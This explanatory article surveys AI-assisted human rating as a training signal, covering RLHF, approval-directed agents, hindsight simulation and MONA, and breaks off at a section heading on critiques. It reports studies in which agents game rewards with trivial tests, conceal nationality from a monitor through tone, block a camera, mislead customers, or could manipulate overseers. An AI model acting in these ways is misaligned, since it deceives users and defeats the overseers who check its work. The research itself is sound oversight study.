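# AI-assisted human ratings of actions as a training proxy for how good the actions are

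## The unwritten objective and the ratings that stand in for it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate what an AI system does, and training pushes the system towards what they rated well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude. The method needs raters who can tell good work from bad. They often can't when the work is long or technical, at least in the time they have, and one remedy is to give them a second AI system that helps them judge. With or without that help, developers train on the ratings because they can't directly measure what they care about, which is how good the work really is.

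### A change to accept or reject

Suppose a programmer maintains an open-source library, and a user reports that its date-parsing function returns the wrong day in some time zones. A coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs code on its own) submits a change of about twenty lines with a short note explaining the bug. The change passes the project's automated tests. The programmer has about 15 minutes to accept or reject it.

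The developer who trains the agent would like a formula that takes the text of a change and returns a number for how useful it is. Passing the tests is an obvious but imperfect measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review 296 changes to their projects, which AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed the changes much as they would any other contribution, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. Some of those changes did not solve the reported problem. Others solved it but broke something else, or were verbose and ignored the project's conventions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt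 each and could not respond to a reviewer, so the share may well differ for current models.

A developer could patch the formula with a style checker, a penalty for length and more tests, but each patch deals with a complaint that somebody has already made. The programmer would also object to a change that hides error messages, renames a function that other projects call, or hard-codes the one time zone in the report instead of fixing the bug. Nobody could list every such problem beforehand, but the programmer would recognise most of them on sight. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the user has only an "implicit understanding" of the objective, and that some intentions may have no crisp formal statement, so a model has to learn them from examples. The *implicit objective* is what people want from the system, which is unwritten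 and visible only in their judgements of particular actions. An *action* is anything the system does that a person can judge, such as the code change.

So developers use the programmer's verdict instead, betting that judging is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and support it with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once may take exponential time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that there are exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is no easier than answering unless the user also asks for an explanation.

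Code review fits the analogy only in part. A reviewer can reject a change after finding one input that crashes the function, but accepting it correctly requires the change to work on every input, which no single observation can show.

The verdict is also noisy. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted at the time, and its maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so most of the changes they rejected were close. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic checks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Some of it is surely taste, since two competent people can want different things from the same twenty lines.

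### From verdicts to a trained model

Jan Leike, who co-wrote several of the papers behind RLHF, described the method to 80,000 Hours as showing a person a bunch of samples and asking which one they prefer. For the coding agent, the procedure is as follows.

1. The agent produces several changes for the same bug report. In this role it is the *policy*, the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing actions.
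2. A *rater*, here the programmer, scores each change or picks the better of two.
3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rater's scores or choices.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, adjusts the policy so that its changes score higher with the reward model. New changes then go back to the rater and the cycle repeats.

The reward model is there because a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn a task, which is more than any person can watch and grade, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their raters compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model covered the rest.

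Training language models takes far more human effort. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports about 20,000 hours of human feedback for InstructGPT, an early family of models that followed instructions. If rating a code change took 15 minutes, people could rate about 80,000 changes in that time.

### Four quantities and three gaps

Several proxies replace "how good is this change?" before the policy learns anything, and it helps to give each one a symbol.

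| Quantity | Definition | For the code change |
|---|---|---|
| U(a), true value | How good action a really is by the implicit objective | How much better or worse off the library's users are with the change, counting bugs that nobody has found |
| J(a), considered judgement | The rating a person would give after long reflection with all useful help | The programmer's verdict after weeks with the code, every test worth running and every expert worth asking |
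| H(a), assisted rating | The rating the person actually gives, with the assistant and the time available | The verdict after fifteen minutes, with an AI system's list of possible problems on the screen |
| r(a), reward model | The score from a model that predicts ratings | The number that the agent's training uses |

A developer can observe H and r. True value exists, but Leike (2024) said of such tasks in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the ground truth is "out there somewhere" and people usually get only proxies for it. Considered judgement is hypothetical, since nobody spends weeks evaluating twenty lines.

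The total error in the training signal splits exactly into three parts:

r(a) − U(a) = [J(a) − U(a)] + [H(a) − J(a)] + [r(a) − H(a)]

Suppose the change fixes the time-zone bug but also lets malformed dates through, which an attacker could exploit. Say its true value is 2 on a ten-point scale. After weeks of study, the programmer would find the hole but underestimate how many other projects depend on the function, and would rate the change 3. In fifteen minutes, with an assistant whose list of problems omits the hole, the programmer rates it 8. The reward model, trained on many short, well-explained changes that were accepted, scores it 9. That score is 7 points too high, with 1 point of error between the true value and the considered judgement, 5 between the considered judgement and the assisted rating, and 1 between the assisted rating and the reward model's score.

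These errors can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out for one change and add up for the next. They do harm when they favour some kinds of action over others. A constant error would do no harm, because if every change were rated two points too high, the better ones would still get higher ratings and the policy would learn the same thing.

**True value and considered judgement** can differ because reflection can't reveal everything that matters. Some facts about a change are not available to anyone yet, such as how people will use the library next year. It also matters whose judgement is used. Leike and colleagues deliberately set that question aside and consider one system and one user. Real projects have to hire raters, and Casper and colleagues note that about half of those OpenAI reported working with were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and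 34. A different pool might have a different considered judgement, and nothing later in the process would reveal the difference.

An assisted rating can differ from the rater's considered judgement because the rater is rushed, tired or lacks expertise. Casper and colleagues observe that raters paid per example have a reason to cut corners. More time alone is not enough to fix the problem. Casper and colleagues cite one experiment in which people checking summaries of a passage missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit, and another in which people overlooked security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced.

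The reward model makes ordinary prediction errors when it estimates assisted ratings, because it was trained on a limited number of them and must score changes unlike any that were rated.

An *assistant*, the AI system that helps the rater, directly affects only the middle gap, between the rating and the considered judgement. If it shows the programmer a malformed date that the parser accepts, the rating might drop from 8 to 4, close to the considered judgement of 3. The considered judgement stays at 3, because its definition already includes all useful help. The reward model now has better ratings to imitate, but it still has to learn to recognise such holes in changes that no rater saw, and a verdict that depends on a subtle flaw may be harder to predict than one that depends on tidy formatting. Help does not always narrow the middle gap. A programmer who sees a list of six trivial problems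 may assume that somebody has already looked for the serious ones.

Even a perfect reward model would not determine what the policy learns. Leike and colleagues use "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the reward the trained system seems to pursue, judging by its behaviour. The gap can arise because training stalls or because the system tries too few kinds of action to discover the good ones. More subtly, if every bug reported in training had a small, clean fix, then "solve the user's problem" and "produce a small, clean-looking fix" would earn identical rewards, and the ratings would not show which one the agent had learned.

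### Why unaided rating runs out

In mid-2024, Leike said that people hired to evaluate chatbot responses could still usually tell whether they were good, but he did not expect that to last. An earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), illustrated the argument with a graph of task difficulty against AI progress. As models improve, they can take on harder tasks, while the difficulty of the hardest task an unaided person can judge stays roughly constant.

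METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known measurement of AI models' progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours (two working days) or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, so the figure is little more than a lower bound.

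Two days' work takes longer to review than twenty lines. If checking it takes even a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, each verdict takes more than an hour and a half, and InstructGPT's 20,000 hours would be enough for about 12,500 verdicts. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so agents can produce changes faster than people can read them.

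Length is only a proxy for how hard something is to judge. A one-line change to an encryption routine may be harder to judge than a thousand lines of page layout. Leike and colleagues list other reasons why a person may be unable to judge an outcome. The material can be very technical, like raw machine code, or too intricate to survey, like a large company's network. Its effects can also arrive late, as when a new gene is released into an ecosystem.

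There are good reasons to be cautious about the 16-hour figure. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check whether they were done successfully, so they are the tasks that don't need a human verdict. METR itself reports that performance drops substantially when it scores agents' work holistically. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use that real work is messier, and that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to those that take 30 is much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases in human time.

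Naam's argument is about how often agents succeed at long, messy work, but the programmer still has to judge each change whether it succeeds or not. A large change that is probably flawed needs more careful reading than one that is probably fine. So if agents are worse at messy work than the charts suggest, the case for helping raters gets stronger in the near term.

METR's more recent results support this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR staff considered none of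 the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined and human ratings have to supply the training signal. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a concern for AI-assisted rating because an assistant would do a similar job.

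### How the proposal took shape

The idea of training on approval is older than chatbots. Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly, before the 2017 paper made learning from human preferences practical for modern neural networks. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with Atari games and simulated robots, aiming to handle tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. As a showpiece, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback, though it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip by hand.

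A year later, Leike and colleagues considered outcomes that are harder to judge than a second of video. They called the approach "reward modeling", in which the reward model learns *what* to achieve and the policy learns *how*. For outcomes a person can't judge unaided, they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which systems trained this way on simpler tasks help the user judge the next system. They warn that the paper is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out, and they leave open whether the helper's mistakes grow or shrink as the chain gets longer.

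By August 2022, OpenAI had made training models to assist human evaluation one of three pillars of its alignment research. It wrote that RLHF "has a fundamental limitation" because it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the systems do, and that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Its early attempts included a model that wrote chapter summaries to help people judge a summary of a whole book, and another that wrote critical comments on its own output. In the same statement, OpenAI warned that using AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases and weaknesses in the assistant.

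## Rating an action before or after its results are known

The programmer can rate the agent's code change when it arrives, or merge it, wait a month and rate it by the results. A rating given on arrival is only as good as the programmer's predictions. Waiting removes the need to predict, but the later rating rewards whatever made the results look good, including steps the programmer would have refused if asked. The oldest proposal for training on approval uses ratings given before the results are known.

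### An agent that does what its overseer would approve

Paul Christiano described the approval-directed agent in a 2014 essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. The agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the notation above, it maximises the expected value of J(a), the considered judgement. The overseer does not need to rate every action, because the agent predicts the ratings.

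A goal-directed agent takes whichever action it predicts will best achieve the goal its developer specified, even if nobody would understand why. In chess, it plays the move most likely to win. An approval-directed agent instead plays the move its overseer thinks is best, so if the overseer is a weak player, the agent will lose games it could have won.

Christiano accepts this because he expects the failures to be milder. If an apathetic overseer rates superficially, an approval-directed agent does sloppy work and somebody soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who would correct it. Approval-direction also lets the developer wait until a strange situation arises before deciding how the agent should handle it.

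### Three conditions for assisted approval

None of this helps if the overseer can't judge the actions. Christiano's later essay on Arbital, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, turned the definition into a training procedure that includes assistants.

1. A learner, A, proposes an action. In 99 cases out of 100 the system simply takes it.
2. In the remaining case a second learner, B, may challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores zero.
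3. If B challenges, the system does nothing yet. A human operator examines the proposal, with help from as many further approval-directed agents as she needs.
4. The operator gives A a score of plus or minus one for the proposal, and B plus or minus one for the challenge. A then has to propose something again.

The operator scores a challenged action without seeing its results. Christiano hopes that three conditions hold, but each fails in a different way.

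*Explicability* means that AI systems can explain an action nearly as well as they can choose it, and that their explanations are rigorous enough to separate right actions from wrong ones. Christiano illustrates the difficulty with a drone, which is much easier to train on how well it flies than to train to explain why a particular motor command suits a particular gust of wind. A coding agent without this ability might find a fix that works but be unable to show why it works, so the programmer would have to either reject good work or approve it on trust.

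*Efficacy* means that the operator, with her assistants' help, can evaluate an explanation as if she were as smart as they are. If she can't, a correct explanation and a persuasive wrong one get the same score. Christiano's version is strict because the operator and her assistants must learn to evaluate explanations without any outside source telling them which ones were right.

*Soundness* means that the learner can't earn approval by undermining the evaluation. Without it, A might find actions that are useless but immune to criticism, or actions that compromise the operator's judgement or software as soon as she looks at them. The operator can discover some of these attacks by running the procedure and then fix it, but this only works for attacks that do tolerable harm the first time. Christiano had earlier suggested passing every output through a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" program.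 He withdrew the idea because A and B might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, so limiting its intelligence would not guarantee anything.

He also points out that explicability and efficacy are trivial to achieve when direct feedback is available, since the operator can let the agent do the task and score the result. They become demanding when a person can't tell whether the task succeeded, when the task takes a very long time, or when doing it would let the agent interfere with the evaluation. Waiting for results is also least attractive in these cases.

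### A change that breaks in a month

Suppose the coding agent can fix the time-zone bug in three ways. It can write today's offset for every time zone into the code, which is short and passes the tests but fails when the clocks change next month. It can look up the offsets properly but also make the function return today's date whenever it can't read its input, which stops the error reports but silently corrupts people's data. Or it can look up the offsets properly and change nothing else, which takes more lines than the first fix for no visible gain. On a ten-point scale, the ratings might look like this.

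| Change | Rated on arrival | Rated after a month | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes in today's offsets | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks up offsets and hides unreadable dates | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Looks up offsets only | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The programmer rates the first change highest on arrival, because they don't think about the clocks. After a month they rate the second highest, though they would have refused it on arrival, seeing no reason for a time-zone fix to touch the error handling. The proper fix ranks second both times. The programmer would need better foresight to avoid the first mistake and a better record of the month's events to avoid the second.

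In ordinary RLHF, people rate responses as soon as they see them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces this practice to the rapid, local comparisons in the 2017 experiments and argues that such ratings can mislead when the consequences are delayed. Waiting briefly for results does not necessarily improve the ratings. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) examined 2,849 actions from 167 runs of AI agents, about 17 per run. When the judges could also see each action's immediate result, the actions moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking.

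In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away before heating it. Seeing the immediate result of each action raised the judge's score for that mistake to 0.90 and lowered its score for opening the microwave to 0.18. The score for opening the microwave recovered to 0.66 only when the judge could see the mug being heated, and it reached 0.76 when the judge could see the whole run. Similarly, the hard-coded offsets would look just as good after a week without complaints.

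Hindsight also makes ratings depend on luck. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, with an overseer who knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. He suggests that the overseer either rate the decision by what the agent knew when it made it, or make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing gets 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing has an expected rating of only 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

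### Showing raters what happens next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a rating given straight after a conversation encourages the chatbot to inflate expectations. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), the rater first sees a simulation of what the user would do next and what would result.

The formal argument compares two averages of the user's eventual benefit. A foresight rating averages over states of the world according to the user's beliefs after the conversation, so the chatbot can raise it by changing those beliefs. A hindsight rating averages over states drawn from the simulator, which doesn't need the conversation as input. The conversation affects this average only through what the user goes on to do. Liang and colleagues stress that the simulator can be inaccurate, and can even be the chatbot's own model of the world, because its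 mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

They tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $400, buying another suitable one for $500 would score 0.8.

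Training the chatbot on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction, but true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, though neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions had it, and training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and utility.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop in ten of these scenarios, half with each kind of chatbot. The participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

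| Measure (averages) | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and the true utility (p = 0.47).

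The people in this study evaluated only the finished chatbots. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied both the training ratings and the simulated outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how human raters would use a simulated future. The shopping task also suits hindsight unusually well, because one line of text can reveal whether a television has 8K resolution, and the chatbot can't change that fact. Liang and colleagues concede that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. For the code change, the simulation would have to include a change of the clocks, which a person or a model would have to anticipate.

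### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite side. They worry about reward hacking that needs at least two steps to get the high reward. An agent might weaken the tests in one step and write code that passes them in the next. A rater may see nothing wrong in either step, but an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning will still learn the combination, because the training credits each step with all the reward that follows.

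The name is short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose, at step i, the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[rewards from all later steps],

where sᵢ is the situation and aᵢ the action. MONA drops the second term and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. If the agent weakens the tests, the easy marks it gets later don't add to the reward for that step, so the step is rewarded only if it looks good to the overseer at the time.

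Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which they knew what the hack would be. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but had no instruction to check how much they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, which code could easily pass without solving the problem. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the same ratings, the agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

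The second environment concerned loan applications. The agent had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced an agent that conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances warmly for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

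The third was a grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera, which lets it score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original project's published results for a neural network to compute how often this happened. With ordinary training, the network hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it hacked the reward in 0% of runs and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

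In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, how much the overseer contributed to the result with tests. If trivial and thorough tests earn the same approval, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer the thorough ones. Lindner replied that the agent would have no reason to move towards trivial tests either, and that the model rating the tests probably rated thorough ones somewhat higher, though its instructions covered only correctness. The team never ran the version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thinks a slightly biased rater is a fair stand-in for a person who finds a weak test odd but can't say what is wrong with it. That seems reasonable, but it means the result depends on hacks looking a little worse than honest work when they are rated.

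Approval must also be based on a forecast of an action's results, not on the results themselves. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the copy's decision. The agent again used a hidden code for nationality, because it could earn approval by steering the copy. They order the options for computing approval by how much each depends on results, starting with the safest.

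| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts finishing the task personally, and asks whether the action would help | Restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The overseer must see why the action helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that a hack produces it |
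| Finishes the task personally in a simulator and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

RLHS belongs near the fourth row, with a simulated customer in place of the overseer, yet it made its chatbots more honest. The difference is in the outcome measured. The shopping task measured whether customers got what they wanted, so an agent could do well only by being useful, whereas the outcome in the loan task was designed to reward discrimination. Raters who already know the results don't have to predict them, but the developer has to trust the record of what happened. A lack of complaints, for example, is poor evidence that nothing went wrong if the agent can hide its errors.

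Farquhar and colleagues see RLHS as a remedy for single-step hacks such as flattery, which MONA does not address. They prefer to keep ratings forward-looking and to address single-step hacks by helping the overseer judge each step. In the programming task, for example, an agent trained with MONA could still write code that listed the expected answers one by one, and the researchers limited this with a length penalty.

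They do not recommend MONA for current systems because, almost by definition, it earns less reward than ordinary training, and less reward means worse work where the reward is accurate. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so no overseer would have approved it. For now, they would rather monitor agents for reward hacking and correct it, and keep MONA for cases where a developer can't trust the monitor to catch every failure.

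A real overseer would not have the perfect foresight of the grid experiment, and the developer would have to train a model to imitate the approval. Heath tried this with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had barely learned to push a box and had little chance to discover how to cheat. This independent, small-scale study therefore leaves open whether learned approval would stay safe once the agent became competent.

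### How far ahead a rater can see

Move 37 illustrates the oldest objection, which Christiano raised himself. An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the action looks good to both the agent and its overseer, so whichever of them judges actions less well limits how well the agent can act. In a later essay on Arbital, he calls this the "common fundamental drawback" of such agents and says it is partly why they are robust.

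Most of his replies rely on the overseer's rating being hypothetical. The overseer can take far longer over a decision than would be practical, with powerful computers, many assistants and even hindsight. J(a) can therefore already take the results into account, so Christiano's scheme doesn't strictly require rating actions in advance. The overseer can also judge smaller pieces of work, such as how a chess program searches rather than its final move, and a system built from many well-judged pieces may be much smarter than the overseer. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* uses AlphaZero, another DeepMind game program, as an illustration. AlphaZero starts with an initial choice of move, and after a long search through possible continuations it may switch to a different one. The second choice is still about the next move, but it takes much more of the future into account.

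Christiano adds that the overseer can be somewhat less capable than the agent. A person can take a few days to evaluate a decision that the agent made in seconds. This is practical if few decisions are reviewed, and his procedure reviews only 1%. It doesn't work if the person would never understand the decision, however long the review took.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), discusses this case, following a discussion by Abram Demski. An agent inventing new nanotechnology might consider a plan built on concepts that no human has, and an imitation of its current overseer could not judge that plan. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for gradually strengthening the overseer would work well. A commenter suggested rewarding the agent for explanations that the simulated overseer can understand. The agent must have built its new concepts out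 of others, and those might be closer to familiar ones. This suggestion again relies on explicability, and whether explicability holds for very advanced work is an open question.

The cap is less severe for the code change, because the programmer already knows that clocks change and only needed a reminder. In cases like this, an assistant can bring the assisted rating closer to the considered judgement without knowing anything the programmer doesn't.

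### Learning to influence the overseer

An agent that does whatever will earn approval might learn to manipulate its overseer into approving. As Byrnes presents it, Demski's solution is for the overseer to rate plans using their current judgement. An overseer would rate a plan to brainwash them highly after it had worked but poorly now, so an agent that relies on the current rating rejects the plan. Byrnes compares this to a person who is proud of being honest and wouldn't trick an admired friend into believing they are honest, because they imagine the friend already disapproving of the trick.

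A theorem presented with MONA shows that the agent has an incentive at each step to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. So it has no reason to prepare a future manipulation, but it can still benefit from making its current proposal sound better than it is. Filan raised a version of this objection, which he attributes to Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training. An overseer who rates a plan in advance has to imagine its results, and an agent can exploit mistakes in what the overseer imagines. For example, an AI system writing a book might open with a paragraph that makes the overseer picture a bestseller, when the finished book would be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepts that an agent can earn approval for a single step by bad means. He expects the hacks that agents are likely to discover by default to look worse than honest work, although a superhuman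 system could perhaps make them look better.

Christiano's more ambitious remedy was to apply approval to the agent's internal steps as well. The overseer would disapprove of a search for weaknesses in her, so the agent would stop there. He didn't know whether existing training methods could shape a system's reasoning in this way. If the agent does look for ways to manipulate the overseer, his main defence is her assistants. They can answer an attempt to deceive her, but they can't help once an action has threatened her or taken over her computer. He left open how well the scheme would work with systems much smarter than their users.

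The agent's prediction of approval can also be wrong. Christiano reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that an agent might predict that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and then do something terrible to maximise it. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction, since it takes very little understanding of people to guess that they don't approve of being killed. Ryan Carey answers in a comment that this is persuasive for actions resembling those people normally take, but that an agent searching for the highest score will look beyond them. For a trained reward model, Carey's argument is stronger than Christiano's, because the search leads to the kinds of actions that were least common in the model's training data.

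Raters can correct such a model only by continuing to rate actions. A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked what would happen if imagined approval drifted away from what is actually good and no feedback corrected it. In Christiano's procedure, the feedback comes from the one action in a hundred that the system sets aside for review, provided that B challenges the action and the operator, with her assistants, can tell what is wrong with it.

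## Help from one assistant: critiques, evidence and partial summaries

Christiano's operator can call on as many assistants as she needs, but researchers who test the idea on real raters usually start with one model giving one kind of help. The model may summarise the parts of a work that is too long to read, show quotations that support a claim, or write a *critique*, a text that points out flaws. The rater still records a score or a choice between two actions, so the later steps can be the same as in ordinary RLHF.

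### Summaries of the parts

Judging a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this by dividing each book into short passages. A model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family summarised each passage. It then summarised each group of ten to thirteen summaries, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book.

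Above the bottom level, the rater sees the joined summaries from the level below and two candidate summaries of them, and picks the one that is better for its length. Otherwise, the model might get better ratings just by writing as much as the limit allowed. Without this help, each comparison would have cost more than 50 times as much, because somebody would have had to read the book.

The drawback is that the rater checks the candidates only against the lower-level summaries, never against the book. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only one passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A rater one level up has no reason to doubt the proposal and might even mark down a candidate that left it out. That rating could be exactly right for the text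 on the screen and still be far from the rater's considered judgement of the book. Omissions are even harder to notice. Small hints of growing resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, and the rater then has no sign that a major theme is missing.

The same could happen with a large code change. If an assistant summarised each file, the programmer might read "handles dates that the parser cannot read" without learning that the function now returns today's date for them. The programmer could still check the file, though. Wu and colleagues count this kind of checking among the advantages of their method, since a person can trace a suspicious sentence down through the levels to the original text.

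Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on 40 popular books published in 2020, and had two people read each book. These readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a score of 5, but the average was well below that of summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level because they contained the errors of every level. Ratings from the upper levels added surprisingly little. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all levels of the whole book, and they offer only tentative explanations for this.

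### Quotations that support a claim

Quotations let the rater see some of the original material. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages and write a paragraph-length answer based on them. Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its passages, and recorded which was better or that they were equally good.

The rater only has to read three quoted passages carefully and decide whether they support a technical claim. This is easier than deciding whether the claim is true, which may take expertise and independent research, even with a search engine. A developer can also write down a clear procedure for checking support, which makes raters agree more often.

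Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to ones written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. A new group of raters saw the system's answers without references and preferred them to the most popular answer on Reddit 69% of the time.

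DeepMind's GopherCite had to support its answers with verbatim quotes. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters to mark whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it, and then to choose between two answers. An answer counted as supported only if the quote convinced the rater, without any further information, that the whole answer was true. Raters marked answers from the best versions of GopherCite as both plausible and supported on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. On the factual questions, they gave both marks to only 83.5% of the dataset's reference answers.

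Yet GopherCite showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A page about a fictional world can support a claim as well as an encyclopaedia can, and a rater who follows the instructions will mark both claims as supported. WebGPT did better than plain GPT-3 on the same test, with 75% of its answers true. Nakano and colleagues credit the search engine's filtering and their instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, whereas Menick and colleagues used whatever Google returned. Even so, one of WebGPT's answers, based on an unreliable page, was that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

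In both systems, the policy chooses the quotations that raters use to judge it, so neither system has an assistant in the strict sense. Nakano and colleagues point out that their training rewards cherry-picking, because a one-sided set of passages can be more convincing than a fair one. They also note that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. They did not let WebGPT fill in forms, but many current agents can.

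A separate assistant has no stake in the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested one that showed raters search results and evidence without giving a verdict. Raters were more accurate with this help. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a bonus for correct ratings, the evidence no longer made a statistically significant difference, and the bonus did not raise overall accuracy. This leaves some doubt about how much the evidence would help good raters.

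### Critiques and planted flaws

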